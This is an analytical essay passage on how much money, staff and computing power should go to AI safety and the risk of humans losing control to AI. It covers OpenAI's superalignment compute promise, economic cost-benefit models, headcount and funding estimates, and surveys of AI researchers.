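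Ord's target applies to the whole world. In *The Precipice* he estimated that humanity spent less than a thousandth of 1 per cent of world output on existential risks. He proposed raising this at least a hundredfold, so that the world would spend more on protecting its future than on ice cream. He suggested that 1 per cent might be a good target in the longer term. With world output near $120 trillion, 1 per cent is about $1.2 trillion a year. That sum has to cover engineered pandemics, nuclear war and every other existential risk as well as AI, and Ord offered no method for dividing it. Like the third, Ord's target rests on a judgement that present spending is far too low. The ice cream comparison shows how small that spending is, but it can't show where extra spending would stop being worthwhile, because people don't buy ice cream to reduce risk.

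In July 2023, OpenAI went beyond recommending a share and promised one. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try to solve the problem of controlling superintelligent AI within four years, and promised the effort 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date". Because the promise was based only on computing power the company already had, safety's share of the total over four years could be much smaller than 20 per cent. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power and doubled its supply every year, giving it 100, 200, 400 and 800 units over the four years, or 1,500 in all. If the safety work got 20 units every year, its total would be 80, or 5.3 per cent. If the promise meant 20 units spread over the four years, its share would be 1.3 per cent.

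Nobody seems to have settled which of these OpenAI meant. One source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) said the company never told the team whether to expect 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent each year, or most of it at the end. About half a dozen unnamed sources told Kahn that the team never got close to 20 per cent, however the promise was read, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it.

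The company had said that it expected many teams to contribute to the work, so other groups could have used some of the promised computing power. But OpenAI had never defined the promise precisely, so outsiders could not check whether it was kept. OpenAI later also disbanded a smaller team that promoted its mission of making AI benefit everyone, and moved the team's seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

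The AI Futures Project designed its own proposal so that outsiders could check it. Auditors inside each company would make sure that at least 70 per cent of its computing power served outside customers and at least 25 per cent went to safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making AI more capable. Safety and capability research are hard to tell apart, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its products would then give its competitors the same improvements. The safety minimum would start at about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm if companies used it all for capability research, and rise if the rule worked. The group calls its proposals tentative and says it spent "the better part of a week" on them, so the percentages are best read as examples.

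These targets are also shares of different totals. If a company spends $100 million a year on computing power, with $60 million for research and $40 million for serving customers, a third of the research spending is $20 million and a quarter of the total is $25 million. The smaller fraction therefore requires more spending on safety.

Any share given to safety also has to be taken from another use, as the economist Li Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Gan models a company that starts with 50 per cent of its computing power in capability research, 5 per cent in safety research and 45 per cent serving customers. Taking more for safety from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. Taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time but also makes customers wait for better systems. In one scenario,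 where full-speed development has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety early on lowers the chance to 51 per cent. Where the chance starts at 25 per cent, the same approach lowers it to 14 per cent. The starting risks and the effect of safety research on them are assumptions. Still, customers give up the same amount in both cases, and the risk falls by more than twice as much when the danger is greater, which illustrates why one percentage can't suit everyone.

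The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes that the effort put into safety should depend on the level of danger. It suggests setting thresholds for automated AI research that is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to shift resources from that research to making it safer or to using existing AI more widely. Companies would face little extra cost while the risk stayed low. But regulators would need to know when a company had crossed a threshold, so somebody would have to pay to measure the danger well before it became severe.

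## What cost-benefit analysis says society should spend

Most proposed targets for AI safety, such as a third of research budgets, came without a calculation. Cost-benefit analysis provides a way to make one, in which an analyst puts a money value on the harm a programme would prevent and recommends the programme if that value exceeds the cost. Economists and philosophers have applied the method to AI, and their figures for the United States range from about $1 billion a year to several trillion.

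### The Covid-19 comparison

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) compares the risk from AI with the risk from Covid-19. Covid-19 posed a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent, and Americans responded by cutting back their economic activity, which cost the country nearly 4 per cent of a year's gross domestic product (GDP). Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. At the same rate, a 1 per cent risk would justify giving up about 13 per cent of one year's GDP, or 1.3 per cent a year for ten years.

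Jones doesn't want to rely on the comparison, because the pandemic was short and he sees little reason to think that 4 per cent was the right amount. In an earlier study with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he estimated that Americans would have given up 28 per cent of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a mortality rate of 0.44 per cent.

The comparison with the pandemic is also imperfect because the 0.3 per cent is roughly the share of people who died despite the precautions. Society gave up output to prevent other deaths, and nobody knows exactly how many it prevented. People who stayed at home in 2020 also lowered their own risk immediately, whereas nobody can buy personal protection from a machine takeover. The pandemic shows that people will give up a great deal when a danger is close, but working out how much to give up to reduce the risk from AI requires a price for risk.

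### The value of a statistical life

Governments already have such a price, the value of a statistical life, which they use to decide whether a road scheme or a pollution limit is worth its cost. As Shulman and Thornley explain, researchers estimate it by finding out how much people would pay to lower their chance of dying this year by a small amount, often 1 in 10,000. They can ask people directly, or study what people pay for smoke alarms and bicycle helmets and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 for the reduction, together they would pay $10 million to save, on average, one of their lives, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

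Jones values a life at $10 million. At that value, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). The payment would protect the rest of people's lives, perhaps 40 years or more, so they could spread the cost. Over two decades it comes to 5 or 6 per cent of GDP a year. The $100,000 is their willingness to pay, the most they would give up, and they would pay it only if the money removed the risk completely.

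### How Jones derives the best budget

To allow for spending that only partly works, Jones imagines a typical person who divides an income between consumption, *c*, and reducing the risk, *x*. The probability of extinction, δ(*x*), falls as *x* rises. If humanity survives, the person has a future worth *V*, which counts for β*V* today because people give later years a little less weight. At the best budget, the last dollar does equal good in either use:

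*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β*V*.

The left side is the satisfaction that one more dollar of consumption would bring. The right side is the fall in risk that one more dollar of safety would bring, multiplied by the value of the future it protects. Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing them by *u*′(*c*) × *c* gives

*x*/*c* = [−δ′(*x*) × *x*/δ(*x*)] × δ(*x*) × [β*V*/(*u*′(*c*) × *c*)].

If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, *x*/*c* equals *s*/(1 − *s*), and the equation becomes

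*s*/(1 − *s*) = responsiveness × risk × value of remaining life.

Responsiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of remaining life is measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a value of $10 million equals about 180 years of consumption.

Jones then puts in figures that he considers cautious. He sets the risk at 1 per cent over two decades and responsiveness at 0.01, which means that spending 1 per cent more would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.9999 per cent. The result is

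0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

so the best share of GDP is also about 1.8 per cent. Because the three factors multiply, someone who thinks the risk is a tenth as large would reach the same budget if spending were ten times as effective.

### The full model

Responsiveness changes as a society spends more, because the easiest improvements come first. Jones therefore assumes a curve for the risk:

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*Nx*).

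Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, α measures how well the money works, and *N* is the number of people paying. In his baseline case the risk is 1 per cent, money can remove half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would halve that removable part. The danger arrives after ten years. A society that spends a share *s* of GDP every year until then spends 10*s* years' worth of GDP in all, so the remaining risk is

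0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(10*s*).

Jones's best budget in this case is 15.8 per cent of GDP. Spending at that rate for ten years adds up to 1.58 years' GDP and leaves a risk of 0.67 per cent. The table shows how the answer changes with a change in one assumption.

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP each year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
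| The risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of the removable part | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A statistical life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% | 0.56% |

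More effective spending can mean a smaller budget, as in the fall from 15.8 to 12.5 per cent, because less money is needed to get most of the possible benefit.

Nobody knows the right values for these assumptions, so Jones ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random. The risk, for example, ranged from 0 to 2 per cent, and the share of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all. The best budget averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65.1 per cent of the runs, zero in 33.1 per cent, and between the two in fewer than 2 per cent. When he raised the maximum risk to 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent of GDP, and the share of runs with no spending fell to 12.8 per cent.

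Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar would do more good as consumption. Jones approximates this condition as

ξ × *T* × WTP < 1,

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, *T* is the number of years before the danger arrives, and WTP is what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, in years of GDP. The baseline values give 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. The product falls to 0.6 if money can remove only a fifth as much of the risk, or if it works a fifth as well. It falls to 0.3 if the risk is 0.1 per cent. In all of these cases the best budget is zero.

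### A problem with the baseline result

Jones's figures are inconsistent. He estimates that people would pay 0.6 of a year's GDP to remove all of the removable risk, but his baseline budget totals 1.58 years' GDP, more than twice as much, and removes only two-thirds of that risk.

The cause seems to be that the model counts ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year when calculating the cost. Counting the cost in all ten years has the same effect on the best budget as dividing the risk by ten. Spending then becomes worthwhile only at a risk of about 2.4 per cent, so the baseline risk of 1 per cent justifies none. A risk of 5 per cent justifies spending 8.3 per cent of GDP, and a risk of 10 per cent justifies 15.8 per cent. By a rough recalculation, more than four-fifths of the main simulations would also give zero. The result of the short calculation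 falls too, from 1.8 per cent of GDP a year to 0.18 per cent a year for ten years. That is about $56 billion a year, close to the $49 billion that the comparison with pandemic spending gave for the same risk.

The model figures come from the March 2025 working version. The abstract of Jones's published chapter (2025), which has almost the same title, repeats the figures of 4 per cent, 0.3 per cent and $10 million, and the claim that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. It gives the period of risk as "the next decade or two", while the earlier version gave only the next decade. In an interview with Stanford GSB (2026), his university's business school, Jones again put the minimum at 1 per cent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. He said he couldn't give an exact figure, but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

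Jones's call for large budgets still follows for people who think the danger is greater than his baseline. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. If all of that risk fell within the next decade, the best yearly budget in the corrected model would still be between 8 and 16 per cent of GDP. Much of the risk may fall later, though, which would lower that budget.

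### A list of measures with prices

Shulman and Thornley ask whether a particular list of measures is worth buying. They begin with Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. The chance of at least one is 1 − (0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17 per cent, which is 1.85 per cent per decade at a constant rate. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and the world's population should stay below 9 billion until 2035. The average American's chance of dying in one this decade is therefore at least 5/9 of 1.85 per cent, or about 1 per cent, which is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

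Their package would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, and most of it would go on pandemics. Extending the Biden administration's biodefence plans to ten years would cost about $176 billion, and a network that checks waterways and wastewater for new pathogens would cost another $122 billion. They allow up to $10 billion each for reducing nuclear risk and for AI. The AI money would pay for research on making powerful systems do what people intend, studies of how these systems work inside, and work on laws and institutions.

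Shulman and Thornley assume that the package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, so that it would prevent one in at least 1 of every 1,000 ways the decade might go. For the 330 million Americans, the benefit is

0.1% × 5/9 × 330 million ≈ 181,500 lives,

181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion.

The $7 million is the lowest of the Department of Transportation's figures. The paper also discounts the benefit by 7 per cent a year for ten years, because it comes later than the cost. That leaves $646 billion, which is still well above the package's cost. In the paper's view, a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic, and the benefits would then be more than five times the costs.

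Most of their choices make the test harder to pass, but the 0.1-point reduction in risk is a judgement. They call it a low bar and do not derive it from estimates for each measure. It could be somewhat too high without changing the verdict, because the package would break even at about 0.06 points. The calculation is also little help in assessing AI spending on its own. In their figures, AI accounts for more than half of the century's risk but only about 3 per cent of the package's cost. By their method, the $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That makes it worth spending on modest assumptions, but the calculation does not show that spending should stop at $10 billion.

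About 80 per cent of the years of life that the package would save belong to Americans who are already alive. Their share of the benefit, $517 billion, exceeds the cost on its own. Shulman and Thornley deliberately based their case on benefits to people alive today. Longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, often argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent so many future lives. Many people reject that premise, and Shulman and Thornley add that it would justify far too much. A government that acted on it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks for tiny reductions in risk. It might also build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, and voters would soon replace it. Shulman and Thornley argue that a government that funded everything that passed the ordinary cost-benefit test would reduce existential risk by almost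 as much.

Counting only harm to people now alive makes the case for spending acceptable to many more voters, but it would leave out most of the harm if machines took over gradually during the next century and mainly hurt people not yet born.

### Paying to remove the risk altogether

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much a planner acting for all of humanity would pay to eliminate the risk. Their calculation starts when AI takes over the main decisions. The economy grows by 1.75 per cent a year without the takeover and by 5 to 40 per cent with it. If the AI has goals that suit people, and can correct those goals as it learns more, people live in abundance. Otherwise they die, at once or later. The planner can guarantee the good outcome by giving up a fixed share of consumption every year for ever.

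In one case there is a 1 per cent chance of extinction at the takeover and a further 1 per cent chance of extinction 50 years later. Growiec and Prettner assume that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, however rich people already are. The planner would then give up at least 12 per cent of consumption, which they report as "at least 10%". With growth of 30 per cent a year, and a planner who gives the future 3 per cent less weight with each year of delay, the share rises to 25 per cent. For the immediate risk alone, their equations reduce to

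share = 1 − *e*^(−*p*(ln *C*₀ + *g*/ρ)),

where *p* is the risk, *C*₀ is consumption at the start as a multiple of bare subsistence, *g* is the growth rate and ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. The share is large because extinction would destroy a future that is both long and increasingly rich.

The published results imply a *C*₀ of about 47,000, which would mean that a person who consumes $47,000 a year could survive on one dollar a year. If bare subsistence cost $1,000 a year, the lowest result would fall from 12 to about 5 per cent of consumption. That is still a great deal of money, so the error weakens the result but does not overturn it.

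A larger problem is that the 1 per cent risks apply only if a takeover happens. Growiec and Prettner write that even the very low estimate of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who doubts the danger, would justify paying at least 10 per cent of consumption. But in their illustration of his view, a takeover has only a 0.5 per cent chance, and the total risk is about 0.01 per cent. Someone who held that view today would pay far less.

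The payments would also come from an extremely rich future. When consumption grows by 30 per cent a year, giving up a tenth of it sets people back by about four months, which is a much smaller hardship than losing a tenth of consumption in 2026. The model also doesn't link spending to safety, so its result is the most it would be worth paying to eliminate the risk entirely. A government would still need to know how much its spending could reduce the risk.

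Growiec and Prettner think people are more averse to risk than this version of the model assumes. At the level they consider realistic, the planner would give up nearly all consumption to avoid extinction, or would refuse to build the AI unless the immediate risk was below 0.28 per cent. Whether to go ahead with AI at all is a separate question, which Jones took up in a 2024 paper.

### Which users should give up computing power

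A safety programme also needs computing power. Gan's preprint, dated November 2026, compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. It models a regulator who decides in advance how much service customers may lose, then looks for the division of computing power that lowers the risk most. This method doesn't put a price on lives. In the main case, customers lose 11.5 per cent of the service they would have received during 18 months of rapid development, or about two months' worth.

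Gan takes the starting risk of 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, where it is the chance that humans permanently lose control. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would lower this to 40 per cent, and uses that assumption to calculate how productive safety research must be. In the model, safety research builds up knowledge, which lowers every later risk by the same proportion.

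The timing of safety research matters. Giving it a steady 14.8 per cent of computing power lowers the risk only to 58 per cent. Lowering the risk to 51 per cent requires giving safety research more than a third of computing power at the start and less later. Customers lose no more under this schedule than under the steady one. Early findings protect people from then on, and customers lose less when computing power is diverted early, because the models are weaker then and the company has fewer chips.

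The computing power for extra safety work could instead come from capability research. Halving the research share would delay the end of development by only 4.1 months, partly because the company's supply of chips keeps doubling every six months. The better source depends on what happens to the research chips once development is complete. Gan finds that if customers could then use more than 63.5 per cent of all computing power, the extra safety work should draw on the customers' share, because they would lose a lot from a delay to development. Below that level, it should draw on capability research as well.

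This answer can reverse for some real companies. In the model, if capability research already uses more than about 64 per cent of the computing power, it is always the better place to take resources from for safety. Gan reports that the AI company Anthropic spent at least 73 per cent of its computing budget in the first half of 2026 on things other than serving paying customers, and concludes that a company like this should free up resources for safety by slowing its capability work. However, the 73 per cent also includes free users and internal use, so the share spent on research could be below 64 per cent.

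Gan's risk figures also depend on the danger ending when development does. When Gan tested a danger that continued afterwards, a fixed division of computing power with the same limit on lost service left a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe. The comparison between customers and research barely changed, so it is much more reliable than the 51 per cent figure. Gan also tested 13 versions of how safety research might work. Uncertainty about how productive the research was made little difference to the choice between fixed divisions, but not knowing whether it also made AI more capable could raise the risk by nearly 6 percentage points. This is because research that makes AI more capable shortens the delay and leaves the regulator room to demand more of it.

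Other recent papers treat the pace of development as a choice, alongside the budget. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, examines a rule under which a company slows down just enough to keep its monthly risk below a ceiling and moves the freed computing power into safety research. The deadline arises because a rival would need only about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, and Gan examines when a regulator can guarantee both the ceiling and the deadline. As Gan describes them, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) model competing firms that choose once between speed and safety, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) show that faster development can lower the total risk if standing still is also dangerous. Slowing down therefore has to be judged by its benefits and costs, just as spending is.

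### A price taken from small risks

The value of a statistical life comes from what people pay to avoid risks of about 1 in 10,000, and it can't be scaled up indefinitely. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a risk of that size can't pay $10 million to avoid certain death. In Gan's scenario, safety research lowers the risk by 24 percentage points. At $10 million per life, this would be worth $2.4 million to each American, or about 43 years of consumption. Jones partly accounts for this problem by assuming that losing each further dollar hurts more as people become poorer. Without that assumption and the declining returns to safety spending, a rough version of his baseline calculation gives 40 per cent of GDP instead of 15.8.

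The price could also be too low. Wage studies measure how much pay people will accept for a risk of dying while their families and everyone else live on. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people may tolerate more risk to themselves than humanity should tolerate to its survival, because people who die can leave children behind and an extinct species can't. Shulman and Thornley point out that officials have recommended a higher value for preventing cancer deaths than accidental ones, because cancer is a worse way to die, and they think preventing deaths from nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic should also get a higher value.

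None of these studies measured what people would pay to keep control of their future. Suppose people thought life under machine rule would be worth a tenth less than life today. The last factor in Jones's equation would then be 18 instead of 180, and a 10 per cent chance of machine rule would justify as much spending as a 1 per cent chance of extinction. The figure of a tenth is invented, and a survey could ask people for their own, although they might find the question very hard to answer.

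### How much the money would achieve

The analyses differ most over how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk. The $400 billion package is about 1.3 per cent of one year's American GDP. On Jones's baseline curve, spending that much would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume a reduction of 0.055 points, about 12 times as much. On Jones's curve, the package would save about 15,000 American lives in expectation, worth about $150 billion at $10 million each, so it would fail the cost-benefit test. It passes on Shulman and Thornley's assumption, even though they put a lower value on each life.

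Both could be right, because they consider different spending. Shulman and Thornley chose specific measures they expected to work well, most of them against pandemics, whereas Jones's curve describes spending on the scale of the whole economy. The first billion dollars for AI safety could pay for researchers to study problems that almost nobody is working on. The 300th billion in the same year would have to go to people with much less training, or to computing power that nobody yet knows how to use well. A government could therefore fund the best projects first and stop when the next one fails a cost-benefit test, without deciding what share of GDP is ideal. It would also have to watch for research that could raise the risk by making AI more capable, a possibility that Jones's curve leaves out.

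The estimates of risk are expert judgements about events that have never happened, so they are uncertain. They also aren't independent, because several of the papers use the same few forecasts and surveys. But the case for a small budget depends on them much less than the case for a large one. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the median extinction forecasts from the 2022 tournament come to about 0.05 per cent per decade for superforecasters and 0.4 per cent for AI experts. Both are far below the level at which the corrected version of Jones's baseline would justify any spending. By Shulman and Thornley's method, however, spending $10 billion on AI over the decade would be worthwhile if it removed about 0.2 per cent of the risk forecast by the AI experts, or about 2 per cent of the risk forecast by the superforecasters.

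## How much attention the prospect gets now

Cost-benefit analysis has produced recommended budgets ranging from about $1 billion to more than $300 billion a year, but no official body seems to publish figures on present effort. The available numbers come from volunteers who counted staff, pollsters and news reports. Nearly all of them cover AI safety in general, and attention to replacement is only a part of that.

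### Working time

In September 2025, an analyst counted about 1,100 full-time equivalents working on AI safety, with about 600 in technical research and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. Three years earlier, the same analyst had estimated 300 in technical research and 100 in non-technical work. The careers charity 80,000 Hours says in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that 1,100 may be an undercount, because it includes only organisations that explicitly call their work AI safety. The charity's own estimate is "a few thousand people".

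The analyst used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then guessed from their websites, LinkedIn pages and publications how many people at each worked on safety. Readers soon found both overcounts and undercounts. One group appeared twice, and a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there did work relevant to the most advanced AI. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical researchers, not the 10 listed, and that many Chinese groups were missing.

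Another reader noticed that the new count had also raised the figures for earlier years, suggesting that the analyst kept finding groups that had existed for a long time. If that is still happening, the reader estimated, the true total is 50 to 100 per cent higher than the current figure, or between 1,650 and 2,200. That is not far below the charity's estimate. The analyst replied that a change of method explained part of the rise in the earlier figures. The new method assigns each organisation its 2025 staff numbers for every year since its founding, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. This inflates the early figures and hides some of the growth since then.

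Even so, technical staff in the count grew by 21 per cent a year and non-technical staff by about 30 per cent. At those rates the total would have reached nearly 1,400 by September 2026. Other evidence suggests faster growth. Research fellowships, the usual way into the field, were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. If half of them took safety jobs, they would about equal the whole 2025 count. Either the field is growing very quickly, or many fellows attend more than one programme or never find a job in the field. One prestigious programme reports that 80 per cent of its earlier alumni went on to work in AI safety, but the share is probably lower for less selective programmes.

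Few of the people in the count work for governments. It includes 75 people at the UK's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for a total of 135. The International Atomic Energy Agency has about twice as many nuclear inspectors. The numbers for AI companies are also small, with 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. OpenAI also has 10 governance staff, and the combined 25 would be less than 1 per cent of a workforce of about 3,000. These company figures are among the least reliable in the count, because outsiders can't easily see who does safety work. One reader put Google DeepMind's team at more than 40.

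Only some of this work concerns replacement. The count includes researchers who stop chatbots from explaining how to make a nerve agent as well as those who study whether a machine would resist being switched off, and only the second kind of work is directly about who stays in control. Nobody has measured what fraction of the work bears on losing control. If it is half, about 550 people were working on replacement in 2025.

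80,000 Hours compares the few thousand people in AI safety with the staff of the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity with 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and the World Health Organization, which has more than 8,000. The field is small beside these, but much of the work in conservation and public health consists of applying known methods, such as managing land or running vaccination campaigns. Similarly, renewable energy employed about 16.2 million people in 2023 because the equipment has to be built and run. People in AI safety are mostly still looking for methods, so a fair comparison would be with the researchers in those fields, who are far fewer.

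### Money

Work on the risks of advanced AI had little funding in 2015. The charity evaluator GiveWell, in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), found two institutes with budgets of about $1 million a year each and a couple of newer organisations. Elon Musk had also given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute to distribute to researchers.

Philanthropy has grown more than tenfold since then. By 2026, between 30 and 60 grantmakers worldwide were distributing hundreds of millions of dollars a year for AI safety. Well over half of that probably came from one foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Its priorities strongly affect which projects go ahead, and the field could shrink quickly if they changed.

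These grants don't include what companies and governments spend on their own staff, but payroll gives a rough estimate of the total. If each worker costs $250,000 a year in salary, office space and support, the 1,100 people in the count would cost $275 million, and 3,000 people would cost $750 million. The hundreds of millions from philanthropy shouldn't be added to this, because they pay for many of the same people. About $500 million a year is a reasonable middle figure.

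The estimate leaves out most computing power, which could be the largest cost. If a single company used 5 per cent of a $10 billion computing budget for safety research, that would add $500 million. The true total could easily be several times the middle figure.

Even a generous total for safety spending is small compared with investment in AI itself, which Aguirre put at hundreds of billions of dollars a year in early 2025. If safety spending were $2 billion and investment only $200 billion, companies and investors would spend $100 on advancing AI for every dollar spent on making it safe. With the middle figure for safety spending, the ratio is at least 400 to 1.

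### Research and computing power

The share of research that concerns safety is a little better documented. Bengio and colleagues estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety, and that share may be falling. The number of machine-learning papers has grown by about 41 per cent a year, roughly doubling every two years. If the number of safety papers grows only as fast as the technical safety workforce, at 21 per cent a year, their share shrinks by about a seventh each year, falling from 2 per cent to about 1.25 per cent after three years. The workforce figure probably understates growth, so the share may be falling more slowly or not at all.

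Non-technical research has expanded too. In 2022, 45 researchers on Google Scholar listed AI governance as a subject, and by 2025 more than 300 did. Researchers choose these labels themselves, and AI governance also covers privacy, copyright and bias in hiring software, so the rise is weak evidence that replacement is getting more attention.

A better sign of interest in replacement itself is who has put their name to work on it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) covers a subject that Good had seldom seen discussed outside science fiction. Its 22 authors include Hinton and Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The subject has become respectable, and some of the people closest to the technology think it is worth their time. But most of these authors have other jobs, and one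 paper doesn't show how much time they spend on the subject.

Outsiders know less about computing power than about any other kind of attention. No AI company seems to publish what share of its computing power goes to safety research, though it could do so in one line of its annual report. OpenAI's loosely defined promise of 20 per cent came closest to a public figure. Gan's model of a typical company assumes a starting share of 5 per cent.

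### What AI researchers think

People often cite surveys of AI researchers as evidence that the risk deserves more attention. The best-known series comes from the research group AI Impacts. Katja Grace, who leads the group, ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to her account in its *FAQ* on the method. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents and was the largest survey of its kind at the time.

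The 2024 round took place that December, but its results came out only in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at any of five leading conferences or in one journal. It received 2,052 responses (10 per cent) and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

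Survey respondents estimated how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe" loss of human power. This question comes closer to replacement than one about extinction alone, although it would leave out a replacement that people found pleasant. The median answer to the general version was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51 per cent of the 1,489 respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

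Respondents also expected powerful AI sooner than before. In 2016, the typical respondent gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 round, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. But a nearly identical question in 2024, about when machines could take over every occupation, produced a date of 2098, which is 56 years later. Different wording could have changed the 10 per cent figure a lot too.

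The low response rate is a further problem. In a comment under Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader objected to the previous round's rate of 15 per cent because researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened the survey. AI Impacts had taken some precautions against this. Its *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* reports that the 2022 invitation described the topic very broadly without mentioning risk, and that in the last stage the group paid people $50 to finish. These steps should have attracted some people with no interest in the subject, but we still don't know what the 90 per cent of the latest sample who didn't respond would have said.

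A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose everyone who ignored the invitation would have answered 1 per cent. The mean for the whole group would then be

0.1 × 18.2% + 0.9 × 1% ≈ 2.7%.

The survey proves only that about 760 researchers, or just under 4 per cent of those invited, put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Some of those who didn't respond surely agree with them, so the true share is higher. The sample may also miss some of the best-informed people. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less at these conferences.

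Headlines about the 2023 round reported that researchers gave AI a 5 per cent chance of wiping out humanity, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* disputed that impression. A median also doesn't show how much the respondents disagree. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of the 2024 respondents gave 1 per cent or less and a quarter gave 25 per cent or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. One of his readers answered that a 2 per cent and a 17 per cent chance of extinction call for very similar policies. That isn't quite true of budgets, since the larger risk could justify spending over eight times as much. But if both risks justify spending far more than is spent now, spending should rise in either case.

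Portfolio reports that 72 per cent of the researchers surveyed wanted more or much more AI safety research. This is the survey's clearest finding for setting priorities, because a person can want more research without trusting any probability estimate. But it doesn't show how much more they wanted, and safety research covers a lot besides replacement.

When asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster pace than at present, 29 per cent chose the present pace and 34 per cent chose a slower one. Only 9 per cent chose a much slower pace, up from 5 per cent.

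More respondents worried about misinformation than about loss of control. When asked about a list of things that might go wrong in the next thirty years, 83 per cent expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI helping to spread false information, 77 per cent about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46 per cent about powerful AI with badly set goals.

The contrast is even greater when researchers have to come up with the dangers themselves. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the British programme RAI UK, describes thousands of answers to an open question. The person who read and sorted most of them found the concerns "far more plural, immediate, and socially-grounded" than talk of extinction suggests. Portfolio reports that, in what appears to be the same survey, 3 per cent of respondents named existential risk as their main concern.

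The two surveys are compatible. Someone can worry mostly about deepfakes, which are already here, and still put the chance of a later catastrophe at 10 per cent when asked. A question that names a danger measures how likely people think it is. To measure how much they think about it, a survey needs an open question, and by that measure most AI researchers give replacement very little attention.

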